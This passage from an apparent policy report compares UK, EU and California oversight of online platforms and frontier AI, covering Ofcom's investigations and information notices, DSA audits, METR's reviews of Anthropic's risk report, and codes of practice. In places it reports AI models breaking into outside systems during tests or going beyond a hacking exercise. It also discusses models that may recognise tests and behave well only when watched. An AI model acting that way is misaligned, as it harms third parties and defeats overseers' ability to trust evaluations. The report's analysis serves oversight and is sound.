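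Woods and Perrin's cycle of testing and retesting would have dealt with this sooner. The DSA kept their yearly repetition but left out the agreed test of whether the harm had fallen, so a company can report the same risk every year without any automatic consequence. The Commission instead had to build a full case, which took two years and seven months from opening proceedings to issuing preliminary findings.

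### Did Meta assess Instants before launch?

In the UK, the main test of the duty to assess risks in advance is Instants, a feature Meta added to Instagram in May 2026. The app sends a photo as soon as the user takes it, with a button to undo, and each recipient can open it once. Some people posted pictures by accident because they didn't realise how quickly the app would share them, according to The News International's *UK regulator probes Meta over child safety risks in Instagram's 'Instants' feature* (2026).

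On 6 October Ofcom opened its first investigation of Meta under the Online Safety Act (Fox, 2026, *Ofcom opens first investigation into Meta under Online Safety Act*). It is examining whether Meta adequately assessed the risks of illegal content and harm to children before launching its Instants feature. Meta says it did the assessment and told Ofcom about the feature before the launch (Loupia, 2026, *Le Royaume-Uni enquête sur les risques de la fonction Instants de Meta*). Ofcom has not made a finding. If Meta did carry out an assessment, the dispute will be about whether it was good enough.

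When the Molly Rose Foundation (2025), a British suicide-prevention charity, asked Ofcom to investigate Meta, it argued that if a company is rushing to fix a danger, a sufficient risk assessment should already have identified it. This is a simple way to test an assessment after the event, and it is fair for dangers the company could have foreseen. It would be too harsh on a company that finds a new problem and fixes it quickly, and applying it carelessly would discourage companies from fixing anything in public.

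The case also exposes a gap in the OSA, which does not generally require providers to send Ofcom their assessment of a new feature before launch. In May 2026 five large services promised to notify Ofcom whenever they updated their assessments before a significant change, which Ofcom (2026) described as going beyond their legal duties. TikTok said it would do so only where the law required it. Without that notice, Ofcom may first learn of a new feature when the public does. Users had Instants for about five months before the investigation began.

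### The steps in the EU's AI code

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out a more demanding process than either platform law.

The developer begins with four risks that the code names:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

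The developer must also look for other systemic risks. For each one, it writes scenarios, which are step-by-step accounts of how the model could lead to the harm. For example, someone with a biology degree might use the model to find out why an attempt to grow a dangerous virus keeps failing. The developer uses the scenario to decide what to measure, in this case whether the model can solve laboratory problems that normally need an expert.

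The developer then runs evaluations. Testers have to try hard to bring out everything the model can do, since a weak test would make it look safer than it is. The developer combines the results with other evidence to estimate how likely and severe the harm is.

The developer must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, a step that the DSA lacks. It must define in advance the levels of risk it will accept, normally by describing capability thresholds, which are abilities that would make the model too dangerous without stronger safeguards. It then compares the model with these thresholds, leaving a margin for error. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must not go ahead until it has reduced it. The developer explains its decision in a report to the AI Office, normally by the time it puts the model on the market, and must update the report if something later undermines the reasoning.

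Leading developers had adopted similar steps before the code existed. In May 2025, for example, the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 described a small trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who could also use the model scored 63%. Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with such weapons, and released it with stricter safeguards.

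This process avoids several of the platforms' faults. The evidence concerns a particular model, whereas Temu's evidence concerned a whole industry. The trial had a comparison group, so it measured what the model added. TikTok never published such a measurement for its screen-time tool. The work happens before release, and the result can change the decision. The code also calls for developers to run lighter tests at set points during a model's development, which could reveal a danger while only the company's own staff are using the model.

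Each developer also writes its own thresholds, so two companies can test equally capable models and reach different conclusions, much as X and Meta use "tier 1" for opposite things. A developer under pressure from competitors could raise a threshold as its models approach it. The AI Office should at least require the developer to explain any such change and report what the old threshold would have meant for the new model.

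The step from inherent to residual risk is also as hard to check as it was on Facebook. A trial can show that a model helps people write a better weapons plan, but not how many people would try to carry one out or what share of them the safeguards would stop. Testers can count how often they get past a filter, but a determined attacker may find a method that none of them tried. Facebook could in principle sample its posts to estimate how much abuse material it missed. An AI developer has no such sample of catastrophes, so its final rating depends heavily on argument. METR, an outside evaluator, broadly agreed with Anthropic's low estimate of the risk from misaligned models in 2026, but thought the company's report was far from enough to rule out misalignment confidently.

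The Instants case suggests that it will also be hard to decide which changes to AI systems are significant. A new model clearly is, but developers also make existing models more powerful by connecting them to new tools or letting them work for longer. The AI Office will need to specify which of these changes require a new assessment, or it will end up arguing about each of them after launch.

### Whether the AI Act's definition is too narrow

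These steps apply only to risks that count as systemic, and the AI Act limits these to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Critics say this leaves out too much. Suppose hundreds of millions of people use a few models to summarise the news, and the models all tend to leave out the same points of view. The damage to public debate could be large, but it would come from how many people use the models, and a much weaker model could also cause it. Effects on jobs and inequality may also fall outside the definition, because they build up slowly and are hard to trace to one model's abilities. During the drafting of the code in 2025, civil-society groups objected that it made developers assess the four named risks but gave them much more discretion over risks to fundamental rights.

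Palumbo replies that the two laws differ less than they seem. The AI Act's definition also mentions fundamental rights and "society as a whole", which is broad enough to cover almost anything, and both laws aim to protect much the same interests. Where a model is part of a very large platform, the company's DSA assessment normally counts towards its AI Act duties too. This reply is only partly convincing, because the definition still requires the risk to come from high-impact capabilities, however broad its list of possible victims. A developer could rely on that requirement to leave out the news example.

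A broad definition of systemic risk has not worked well on platforms. "Systemic" can mean that a risk comes from a large technical system, or that it threatens a social system such as elections or public debate. Palumbo thinks the word covers both but finds no accepted theory of how digital services damage social systems. Without one, it is hard to say what a company should measure. The broadest categories in the DSA have encouraged the kind of vague writing that ECNL found. A developer can test whether its model helps someone make a virus, but nobody has a comparable test for damage to civic discourse. A duty to assess that damage before every release would probably produce a lot of text and few changes to the model.

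According to Jóźwiak, some participants at the March 2025 workshop suggested a compromise for the DSA. "Systemic risk" would keep a broad meaning when researchers ask for data and have a narrower one, with benchmarks, when companies assess their own risks. Many other participants worried that narrowing the term too early would make the law less adaptable. The compromise looks right for frontier AI. Developers would have to test for a short list of severe dangers before release, while the AI Office and outside researchers could collect data on slower and more diffuse harms. They could add a harm to the list once someone has found a way to measure it.

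## Outside checks: information demands, audits and researcher access

A company that writes its own risk assessment also chooses the evidence for it, so outsiders need access to its data to find out what it left out. For online platforms, these outsiders can be regulators, auditors or academic researchers. Frontier AI has similar outside checkers, but most of the close checking so far has depended on the developer's consent.

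### What Ofcom can demand

Section 100 of the OSA lets Ofcom send a company an information notice, a legally binding demand for "any information that they require" to carry out online safety functions or decide whether to use them. The company may have to produce figures it has never compiled, run a test, or let Ofcom watch remotely as its algorithms work.

In February 2026 Ofcom sent Meta, TikTok and X notices asking for six kinds of information, including user numbers and the number of appeals by UK users against moderation decisions, according to the Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026). Ofcom also asked how many posts the platforms had removed or made less visible, and how many users had seen harmful content (Stanciuc, *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands*, 2026).

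The last figure would fill the biggest gap in the companies' published assessments, provided they don't base it only on posts moderators removed. A better method is to have reviewers check a random sample of everything users saw. If 150 of 100,000 sampled views are of harmful posts, the rate is about 0.15%, including posts the moderators missed. YouTube has published such an estimate since 2021.

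The three companies asked the High Court to quash the notices. X called its notice "the most burdensome information request X has received from any regulator" and said it would cost millions of pounds. Meta complained that Ofcom wanted detailed information about seven of its services without a clear regulatory purpose. Ofcom replied that it needed the data to judge whether the new regime was working, and that it had already narrowed the request. *Social media giants must provide 'vast' amounts of data to Ofcom* (Hudson, 2026) described the case, *R (Meta Platforms) v Office of Communications*, as the first legal test of the power.

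The court rejected all five of the companies' grounds on 30 October 2026. One concerned a separate part of the OSA, under which Ofcom can make some services publish transparency reports. That regime limits what Ofcom can ask for, and it could not start until June 2026. The companies argued that Ofcom was using its general power to get around those limits. The judges agreed that a public authority can't use a general power to avoid the safeguards on a more specific one, but held that Ofcom had not done so. Transparency reports are meant to inform the public, while the notices collect information for Ofcom's own use, which it might not be allowed to publish. The court thought the point so clear that it refused the companies permission to argue it.

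TikTok also argued that Ofcom had made up its mind too early. It said Ofcom had wanted an in-house database of company information since at least late 2024 and then looked for a legal reason to build one, "working in reverse". The legal test was whether a fair-minded observer would see a real possibility that Ofcom's mind was closed. The court accepted that Ofcom may well have wanted the data before it had the power to demand it. But according to the Administrative Court Blog, a regulator may lean towards a decision as long as it stays open to persuasion, and Ofcom had consulted before issuing the notices.

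Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* reports that the companies had not shown that the requests were disproportionately burdensome. Meta still disagrees, and its spokesperson said that collecting information on this scale "goes beyond what is necessary or proportionate", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026).

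The ruling matters because Ofcom did not have to suspect any of the three companies of a breach. Ofcom can collect the same figures from several platforms simply to see how the industry is doing, which allows comparisons that the published risk assessments do not.

But the public may never see the figures. Section 393 of the Communications Act 2003, the secrecy rule that kept Meta's risk assessments private, also covers them unless the business agrees to disclosure or an exception applies. Ofcom relied on this rule when it refused to release information about its meetings with Meta and TikTok, according to a decision by the UK's information regulator, the ICO. *UK's Ofcom wins legal challenge over secrecy surrounding meetings with Big Tech* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a judge backed Ofcom's reading of the law in a case about meetings with technology companies, and that the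 campaign group Clean Up The Internet said it would appeal. Some secrecy helps Ofcom, because companies have less reason to fight a request if their rivals won't read the answer. But secrecy this broad also stops outsiders from judging whether Ofcom uses its information well.

### What the AI Office can demand

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the AI Office can ask a developer for the documents the Act requires it to keep and any other information needed to assess whether it complies. Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model if that information isn't enough to assess compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the panel of independent scientists who advise the Office. The Office can appoint outside experts to run the tests and demand access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code.

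These powers let the AI Office test a model directly. Direct testing suits AI better than social media, because testers can ask a model the same question a thousand times and change one safeguard at a time, while nobody can rerun a year of Facebook with a different algorithm to see whether it would have spread fewer scams.

The AI Office's power to request information seems narrower than Ofcom's, however, because the AI Act ties it to assessing compliance. Suppose the AI Office asked every developer how often its internal agents had tried to get around a restriction, to see whether the problem was growing across the industry. A developer could object that the industry's trend has nothing to do with its own compliance. The AI Office could answer that it can't judge one company's risk assessment without knowing what is normal, and it might well win, but Ofcom didn't have to make that argument.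 Lawmakers who write or amend an AI law should copy the broad wording of section 100.

### Incidents the regulator does not know about

A regulator can only request information about something it already suspects. When two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, EU officials had no reason to send a request because, according to Brando Benifei, they first learned of the break-in from the company's blog. A duty to report incidents solves this problem, as long as the law defines an incident broadly enough.

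California's definition is narrow. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

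If a model breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the incident may not meet any of these definitions. When a law requires reports only after an injury, regulators lose the evidence from near misses. The EU's code of practice covers more. Developers that follow it must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two.

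Even a broad duty covers only the incidents a developer notices. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of what its models did in tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The company that built the tests had told the model it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the model to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator, and found a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

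So the prospect of an outside reader improved the company's own search before METR had read anything. An outsider would find it much harder to repeat that search independently. If an inspector reads a random sample of *n* transcripts and finds no incident, the true rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. A sample of 3,000 clean transcripts would rule out a rate above one in 1,000 at that confidence level, but 481 million transcripts could still include up to 481,000 incidents. Random sampling works for harmful posts, which are common, but it can't find events this rare. An inspector would do better to test the company's search by hiding known incidents among the transcripts and counting how many it finds.

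### Audits under the DSA

Article 37 of the DSA lets a very large platform or search engine choose the auditor for its yearly audit. To protect independence, the law bars the auditor from selling the company other services related to the audited matters for 12 months before and after the audit. The auditor also can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result.

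The auditor works to a standard of "reasonable assurance", an accounting term that means high but not absolute confidence. It reaches a separate conclusion on each duty, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A company can receive a negative opinion for leaving a detail out of a transparency report or for ignoring a serious danger to children. A count of negative opinions would therefore be a poor measure of how safe the platforms are, and the conclusions on individual duties are more useful. Where those are not fully positive, the auditor must recommend improvements, and the company has a month to set out what it will do or explain why it won't follow the advice.

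Accountants often describe the chance of approving something they should have rejected with a simple formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a breach occurs, control risk is the chance that the company's own checks miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. If an auditor puts inherent risk at 50% and control risk at 40%, and will accept an audit risk of 5%, detection risk must be no more than 0.05 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4), or 25%. The auditor therefore needs tests that would catch a breach at least three times out of four.

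Compliance with some duties is easy to audit. Platforms must give users reasons when they remove a post, for instance, and an auditor can check a few hundred removals. The duty to mitigate systemic risks is harder to audit because nobody has defined how much mitigation is enough. The Knight-Georgetown Institute points out that the Commission's detailed rules for auditors contain no standard definitions, methods or datasets. In the first round of audits, each auditor largely took its own approach and reported few figures. Neither TikTok nor its auditor, for example, considered whether the app's screen-time tool worked. Audited companies also give auditors the benchmarks they use to monitor their own compliance, so without an official benchmark, an auditor may end up testing a company against standards the company chose.

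Critics also doubt the auditors' independence. Jóźwiak lists a "concentrated auditing market" among the Commission's main challenges. With few firms able to do the work, each has a reason to keep its large clients happy. The 12-month rule also lets an auditor sell those clients services on unrelated matters.

Financial auditors can rely on accounting rules that took decades to write, but the DSA's auditors had nothing comparable. It would also be unfair to expect an accounting firm to decide how much harm to teenagers is acceptable in Europe, since that is the job of lawmakers and the Commission. This explains why the audits are weak, but it doesn't make them more useful to someone who wants to know whether a platform is safe.

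The OSA takes a different approach, which addresses independence but not the missing benchmarks. Ofcom can require a report by a "skilled person", an outside expert whom Ofcom appoints or approves and the company pays, and Ofcom sets the questions. According to the law firm Linklaters, Ofcom had previously suggested that it would keep such powers for the most serious cases, but in May 2026 it said it was exploring the use of these reports and of remote inspections of moderation systems and algorithms. This is the better model for frontier AI, because the developer would still pay but could not choose a lenient examiner or a convenient question.

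### Who checks AI developers

Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires a yearly audit. SB 53 makes large developers say how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, so a developer can comply by saying that it used none. The EU's code asks developers to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Developers have invited both government institutes and private organisations to evaluate their models.

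In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute showed how much a government tester can find, but its own test also caused harm. The institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute published the result itself. Its hacking tests included internet access as standard at the time, a practice it has since changed, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Any regulator that plans to evaluate dangerous models will need legal powers and also secure facilities, which auditors of social media have never had to think about.

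METR has gone further than any other private evaluator in checking AI developers from outside. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was an early attempt, and Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts for it. Early in 2026 METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk that AI agents inside these companies would start operating outside their company's control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies held back nothing important to its conclusions. An evaluator that works with several developers can compare them, much as Ofcom can with its data on three platforms.

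### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the catastrophic risks from its models. It raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, from "very low" in February to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

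Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to be good at doing harm covertly, and that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should cause little harm. It also argues that undetected severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely, and that if a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop it in most cases.

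In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read only Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments.

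Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or to the training meant to make the models behave well. A low rating that depends on limited ability becomes less reliable with every improvement, whereas one based on good safeguards might hold for the next model too. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

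The reviewers also found that the public version gave too favourable an impression. Anthropic had removed some examples that led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report could not have known this, and the researchers who compared the DSA's risk assessments faced the same limitation.

Hidden misalignment is hard to rule out because different checks can fail for the same reason. Anthropic draws on several kinds of evidence, including experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately tried to train models badly, and tests of the finished model. Suppose each of three checks would miss a badly misaligned model 30% of the time. If they fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%. But if they fail for the same reason, for example because the model recognises when it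 is being tested and behaves well, the chance stays close to 30%. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

In November METR reviewed another part of the same report, on the risk that AI will speed up AI research faster than people can manage. This time it had a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, the level of ability meant to alert the company before the danger becomes serious. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to say that material had been redacted and whether it mattered to the findings.

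### Is METR independent enough?

METR's access has grown quickly. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that in October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff company computers, desks and almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessment team has, and gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared such a team to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

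Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison between METR and bank supervisors because Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, which a bank can't do to its supervisors. METR also has few staff, has acknowledged that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest if it were held to the independence rules for accountants.

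Critics are right that METR lacks authority. If METR thinks a model has crossed a threshold and Anthropic disagrees, nothing has to happen, whereas a company with a negative DSA audit must at least answer the auditor in writing. The criticism that METR lacks independence does less to explain what it has produced so far. The DSA's auditors meet formal independence rules and wrote reports that revealed little about risk. METR might not meet those rules, yet it told the public that Anthropic's case was far from adequate. Expertise and the freedom to publish seem to have mattered more than formal independence. But METR might stop being so candid if it had a serious dispute with the company that gives it access. An AI law could give evaluators like METR a right of access that the developer can't withdraw, and let the regulator appoint them, as Ofcom does with skilled persons.

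### What an auditor can certify

More authority would not solve the measurement problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" AI developers is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Developers report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the model safer or only taught it to do well on the tests.

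The problem in applying the accountants' formula is detection risk, the chance that the auditor's tests miss a problem. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned and a 50% chance that the developer's own checks would miss it. If the auditor's tests would miss it 10% of the time, the audit risk is 0.5%. If they would miss it 90% of the time, the risk is 4.5%. Nobody currently knows which figure is closer to the truth, and an auditor would need to know that to give reasonable assurance.

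Auditors can still certify many facts. The August report disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic through the platforms it used to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. An auditor could have found this without a theory of misalignment, by comparing the list of places where the filters were supposed to run with the logs of where they did run. An auditor can also check whether a developer ran the tests it described, kept to its thresholds and followed up the alerts from its monitoring.

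Researchers can test methods for detecting misalignment by planting a flaw in a model and seeing who finds it. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model from outside, failed. Four teams are a small sample, and a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. But the experiment suggests that the AI Office should seek more than access through a programming interface when it evaluates a model.

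Until such methods mature, a "positive" opinion on whether a model is aligned would mislead people by resembling an accountant's opinion on a company's finances. METR's format is less misleading because it sets out what the reviewers saw, where they agreed with the company and how much confidence the evidence supports.

### Researchers' access to data

If nobody yet knows how to measure a risk, a regulator also needs outside researchers to develop better methods, and those researchers need data. Platform research has had the same problem, which Article 40 of the DSA addresses. Companies must let qualified researchers, including those at non-profits, use data that is already public on the service, such as posts and view counts. Since 29 October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply for data that companies keep private, such as the results of design experiments.

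A researcher who wants private data applies to a national regulator. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, often Ireland, decides. The applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, show that the data will be secure, and promise to publish the results free of charge. The project must help people to understand systemic risks in the EU or to assess measures to reduce them. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a formal request. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it doesn't have the data or because sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, and it must suggest an alternative. The regulator then has another 15 days to decide whether to change the request.

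This procedure took three years to start because it depended on detailed rules from the Commission. Access to public data, which needed no such rules, has also been difficult. In October 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had imposed burdensome procedures on researchers, often leaving them with partial or unreliable data. Its fine on X that December was partly for obstructing researchers. A company that dislikes scrutiny can evidently hinder researchers a great deal through paperwork and poor tools.

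Several researchers at the workshop that Jóźwiak describes warned against becoming an extension of the regulator, whose priorities are partly political. Article 40 takes this concern into account by letting researchers propose their own questions, although a regulator still decides which projects go ahead.

Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 gives researchers a comparable right. Developers that follow the EU's code promise some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, including versions with fewer safeguards. That allows outsiders to test how a model behaves, but not to study the records of what it did inside the company, where Anthropic found its incidents. Some of those records would be dangerous to publish, because a transcript of a successful attack shows others how to repeat it. The DSA's vetting procedure suits such material well, because researchers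 can study private data in secure conditions and publish only their conclusions. An AI law that adopts this procedure should put the detailed rules in the statute, so that researchers don't have to wait three years for data on models that developers have already replaced.

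## Codes of practice and the protection they give companies

The DSA's auditors struggled because nobody had defined how much mitigation is enough. Companies face the same problem when a law requires "proportionate measures". A code of practice addresses this problem by listing measures a company can take to show it meets the broader duty. Under the OSA, a company that follows the code gets strong legal protection, which critics think goes too far.

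### How Ofcom makes a code

Ofcom begins with evidence about a harm, the possible remedies and their costs, and then publishes a draft for consultation. Section 41 of the Act requires it to consult, among others, representatives of companies, users, children and victims, as well as experts on free expression and privacy. After considering the replies, Ofcom publishes a statement with its decision and reasons.

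The draft code then goes to the Secretary of State, who can order changes on limited grounds such as national security but can't insist on a particular measure. Either House of Parliament then has 40 days, not counting long breaks, to reject the draft. If neither does, Ofcom must issue the code, which takes effect 21 days later. Ofcom can make minor amendments without consulting or going through Parliament if the Secretary of State agrees.

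The first codes, on illegal content, came into force in March 2025, 16 months after the consultation in November 2023. Platforms had no duty under the Act to reduce illegal content during those 16 months, because section 51 suspends each safety duty until the first code on it is in force. Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, defended the long drafting period in evidence for the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026). He said that without a code Ofcom can't measure a company's response, and so can't enforce.

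### What following a code does

Section 49 of the Online Safety Act gives companies a safe harbour. A company that takes the measures a code of practice recommends for a duty "is to be treated as complying" with that duty. It only has to take the measures relevant to its own service, and it keeps the protection even if the harm continues.

Under section 50, departing from the code is not in itself a breach. A company can use other measures if it records them and explains how they meet the duty, and Ofcom must then consider whether they cover all the relevant areas of the service. But courts and Ofcom must take the code into account wherever it is relevant. A company that uses other measures therefore can't be sure it has complied, as it could if it followed the code.

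On 1 June 2026, a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026) described a new measure as "a clear legal expectation". DSIT's *Explanatory memorandum* (2026), published the same day by the UK's science and technology ministry, describes the steps in codes as "not mandatory in themselves". Both descriptions are defensible, because a company can take an equivalent step instead of the recommended one, but if it takes neither it will have trouble showing that it complied.

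The protection in section 49 covers the duties to reduce risk and to handle reports and complaints, but not the duty to assess risk. A company therefore can't avoid enforcement by rating its risks as low and following the few measures that then apply.

Schedule 4 of the Act, headed *Codes of practice under section 41* (2024), controls what Ofcom can put in a code. Measures must be proportionate, technically feasible and detailed enough for companies to understand "what those measures entail in practice". Ofcom's *Our approach to developing Codes measures* describes three ways of writing them. Ofcom specifies an exact action when it has clear evidence that the action works best. It sets an outcome, such as making illegal pages disappear from search results or rank lower, when the result matters more than the method. It uses general wording, for example on setting performance targets, when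 technology is changing or services differ a lot.

### A measure on intimate images

In June 2025 Ofcom proposed that certain services use "hash matching" to detect intimate images shared without consent, including explicit deepfakes. Software converts known images into digital fingerprints, or hashes, and compares the hashes of new uploads with a database of them. A perceptual hash changes only slightly when someone resizes or recompresses a picture, so the software also catches near copies. PDQ, a widely used method, produces a 256-bit hash and usually treats two images as a match if at most 31 bits differ.

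Ofcom recommends a database such as StopNCII, which lets victims hash a picture on their own device without sending it to anyone. This protects the victim, but it prevents the database's operator from checking what the picture shows. Some of the roughly 50 organisations and individuals who commented on the proposal worried that unverified hashes would flag harmless images. Someone could, for instance, submit the hash of a politician's campaign photo. Ofcom drafted guidance on how much of the flagged material human reviewers should check.

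In February 2026 the Prime Minister promised quick action on intimate images, and Ofcom separated this measure from the rest of its June 2025 package. Ofcom announced its decision in May, the minister laid the measure before Parliament on 1 June, and it took effect on 30 September. Even on this faster timetable, the process took about 15 months. Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) notes that some companies already used the technology and that the evidence suggested it was effective.

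Companies responded quickly once they had a deadline. According to Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026), the regulator had contacted 25 high-risk services by late October. Several were installing StopNCII's system, and several others had blocked UK users. Ofcom had also opened investigations into the providers of two pornographic services.

The rest of the package reached Parliament on 16 November 2026. Its measures include detecting child sexual abuse images that nobody has identified before, according to the minister's statement to the Commons, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026). *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that the rules would take effect in February 2027, about 20 months after Ofcom proposed them. The new detection measure covers only content that users share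 publicly, because Schedule 4 doesn't let a code recommend technology that analyses private messages.

Ofcom had also proposed automatic detection of fraud, but it dropped the idea because it had "a high degree of confidence" only in the tools for detecting child abuse images. It plans to consult in spring 2027 on using automatic detection against more kinds of harm. Requiring evidence may have stopped an unreliable tool from becoming the official standard, but it also means nearly two years will pass between Ofcom's first proposal on fraud detection and its next, while fraudsters keep changing their methods.

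### Do the codes ask too little?

Suppose a company finds that scammers use its dating app's "travel mode" to contact people in cities the scammers have never visited. If no measure in the code covers travel mode, the company can take every measure that applies, leave the feature unchanged and still count as having met its duty to reduce the risk.

Campaigners warned about this before the codes came into force. In February 2025, 5Rights Foundation's *Implementation of the Online Safety Act* (2025), a joint briefing by civil-society groups, argued that the codes set a low baseline and that Ofcom was reading its powers too narrowly. Clean Up the Internet, which campaigns against online abuse, warned that "manifestly unsafe platforms" could claim to comply. Its main example was that Ofcom had not included a measure on verifying users' identities.

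Airbnb similarly told Ofcom that very prescriptive codes might lead companies to take the recommended measure instead of investing in something better. Meta wanted more than one way to qualify for the safe harbour on each measure. Ofcom has acknowledged that some measures codify what certain companies already do, so that other risky services will catch up. That is a reasonable way to improve the worst services, but it won't change much at the companies whose practices Ofcom copied.

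Several people who shaped the Act repeated the criticism in November 2026, in evidence for the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026). Lorna Woods, who first proposed the duty of care with William Perrin, said she had perhaps been wrong about how far Ofcom would go "without an explicit steer in the legislation". She pointed out that the codes concentrate on things the Act specifically mentions, such as taking down illegal content and checking ages.

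Damian Collins, who had chaired Parliament's committee on the draft Bill, focused on section 10. He said Ofcom thinks platforms have no general obligation to scan for illegal content, even though the Act requires them to prevent users from encountering it. The wording of section 10 supports him, since it covers measures to "prevent" people from encountering the most serious illegal content. But those measures only have to be proportionate, and Schedule 4 makes Ofcom weigh the accuracy of any scanning technology before recommending it. The new measures on intimate images and child abuse material show that Ofcom will recommend scanning when it trusts the technology. So part of the disagreement is about how much evidence Ofcom should need before it recommends scanning.

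Sir Jeremy Wright, the minister responsible for the 2019 White Paper, defended the Act's broad duties. He told the Lords that a list of online dos and don'ts goes out of date "almost as soon as you have finished writing it". He thinks the Act lets Ofcom do more than it has been willing to do.

Smith sees a problem with broad duties because, under the rule of law and the European Convention on Human Rights, people should be able to predict with reasonable certainty what a law requires of them. This matters to users as well as companies, because a platform that isn't sure what the law requires may remove lawful posts to be safe. Smith expects lawmakers to keep switching between broad duties and detailed rules, as they find the first too vague and the second too rigid.

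Ofcom replied to the main criticisms when it published the first codes in December 2024. It pointed out that the safe harbour is in the Act, so Ofcom can't remove it. Campaigners had suggested a measure telling companies to deal with every risk in their assessments, but Ofcom said this would be too vague to satisfy Schedule 4, and that it couldn't estimate the measure's cost without knowing what companies would have to do. It added measures on accountability and auditing for the risks that remain after a company follows the codes. It also argued that waiting for a more ambitious package would have delayed the duties.

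Ofcom is right about the safe harbour, and its point about speed is convincing for the first codes. Its accountability measures are a weaker answer, because they can make the dating app's directors discuss the scams in travel mode and record their decision, but they don't make the company change the feature. Parliament would have to amend section 49 to fix this, for example by limiting the protection to the particular risks that a measure was written to reduce.

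### Softer instruments under the DSA

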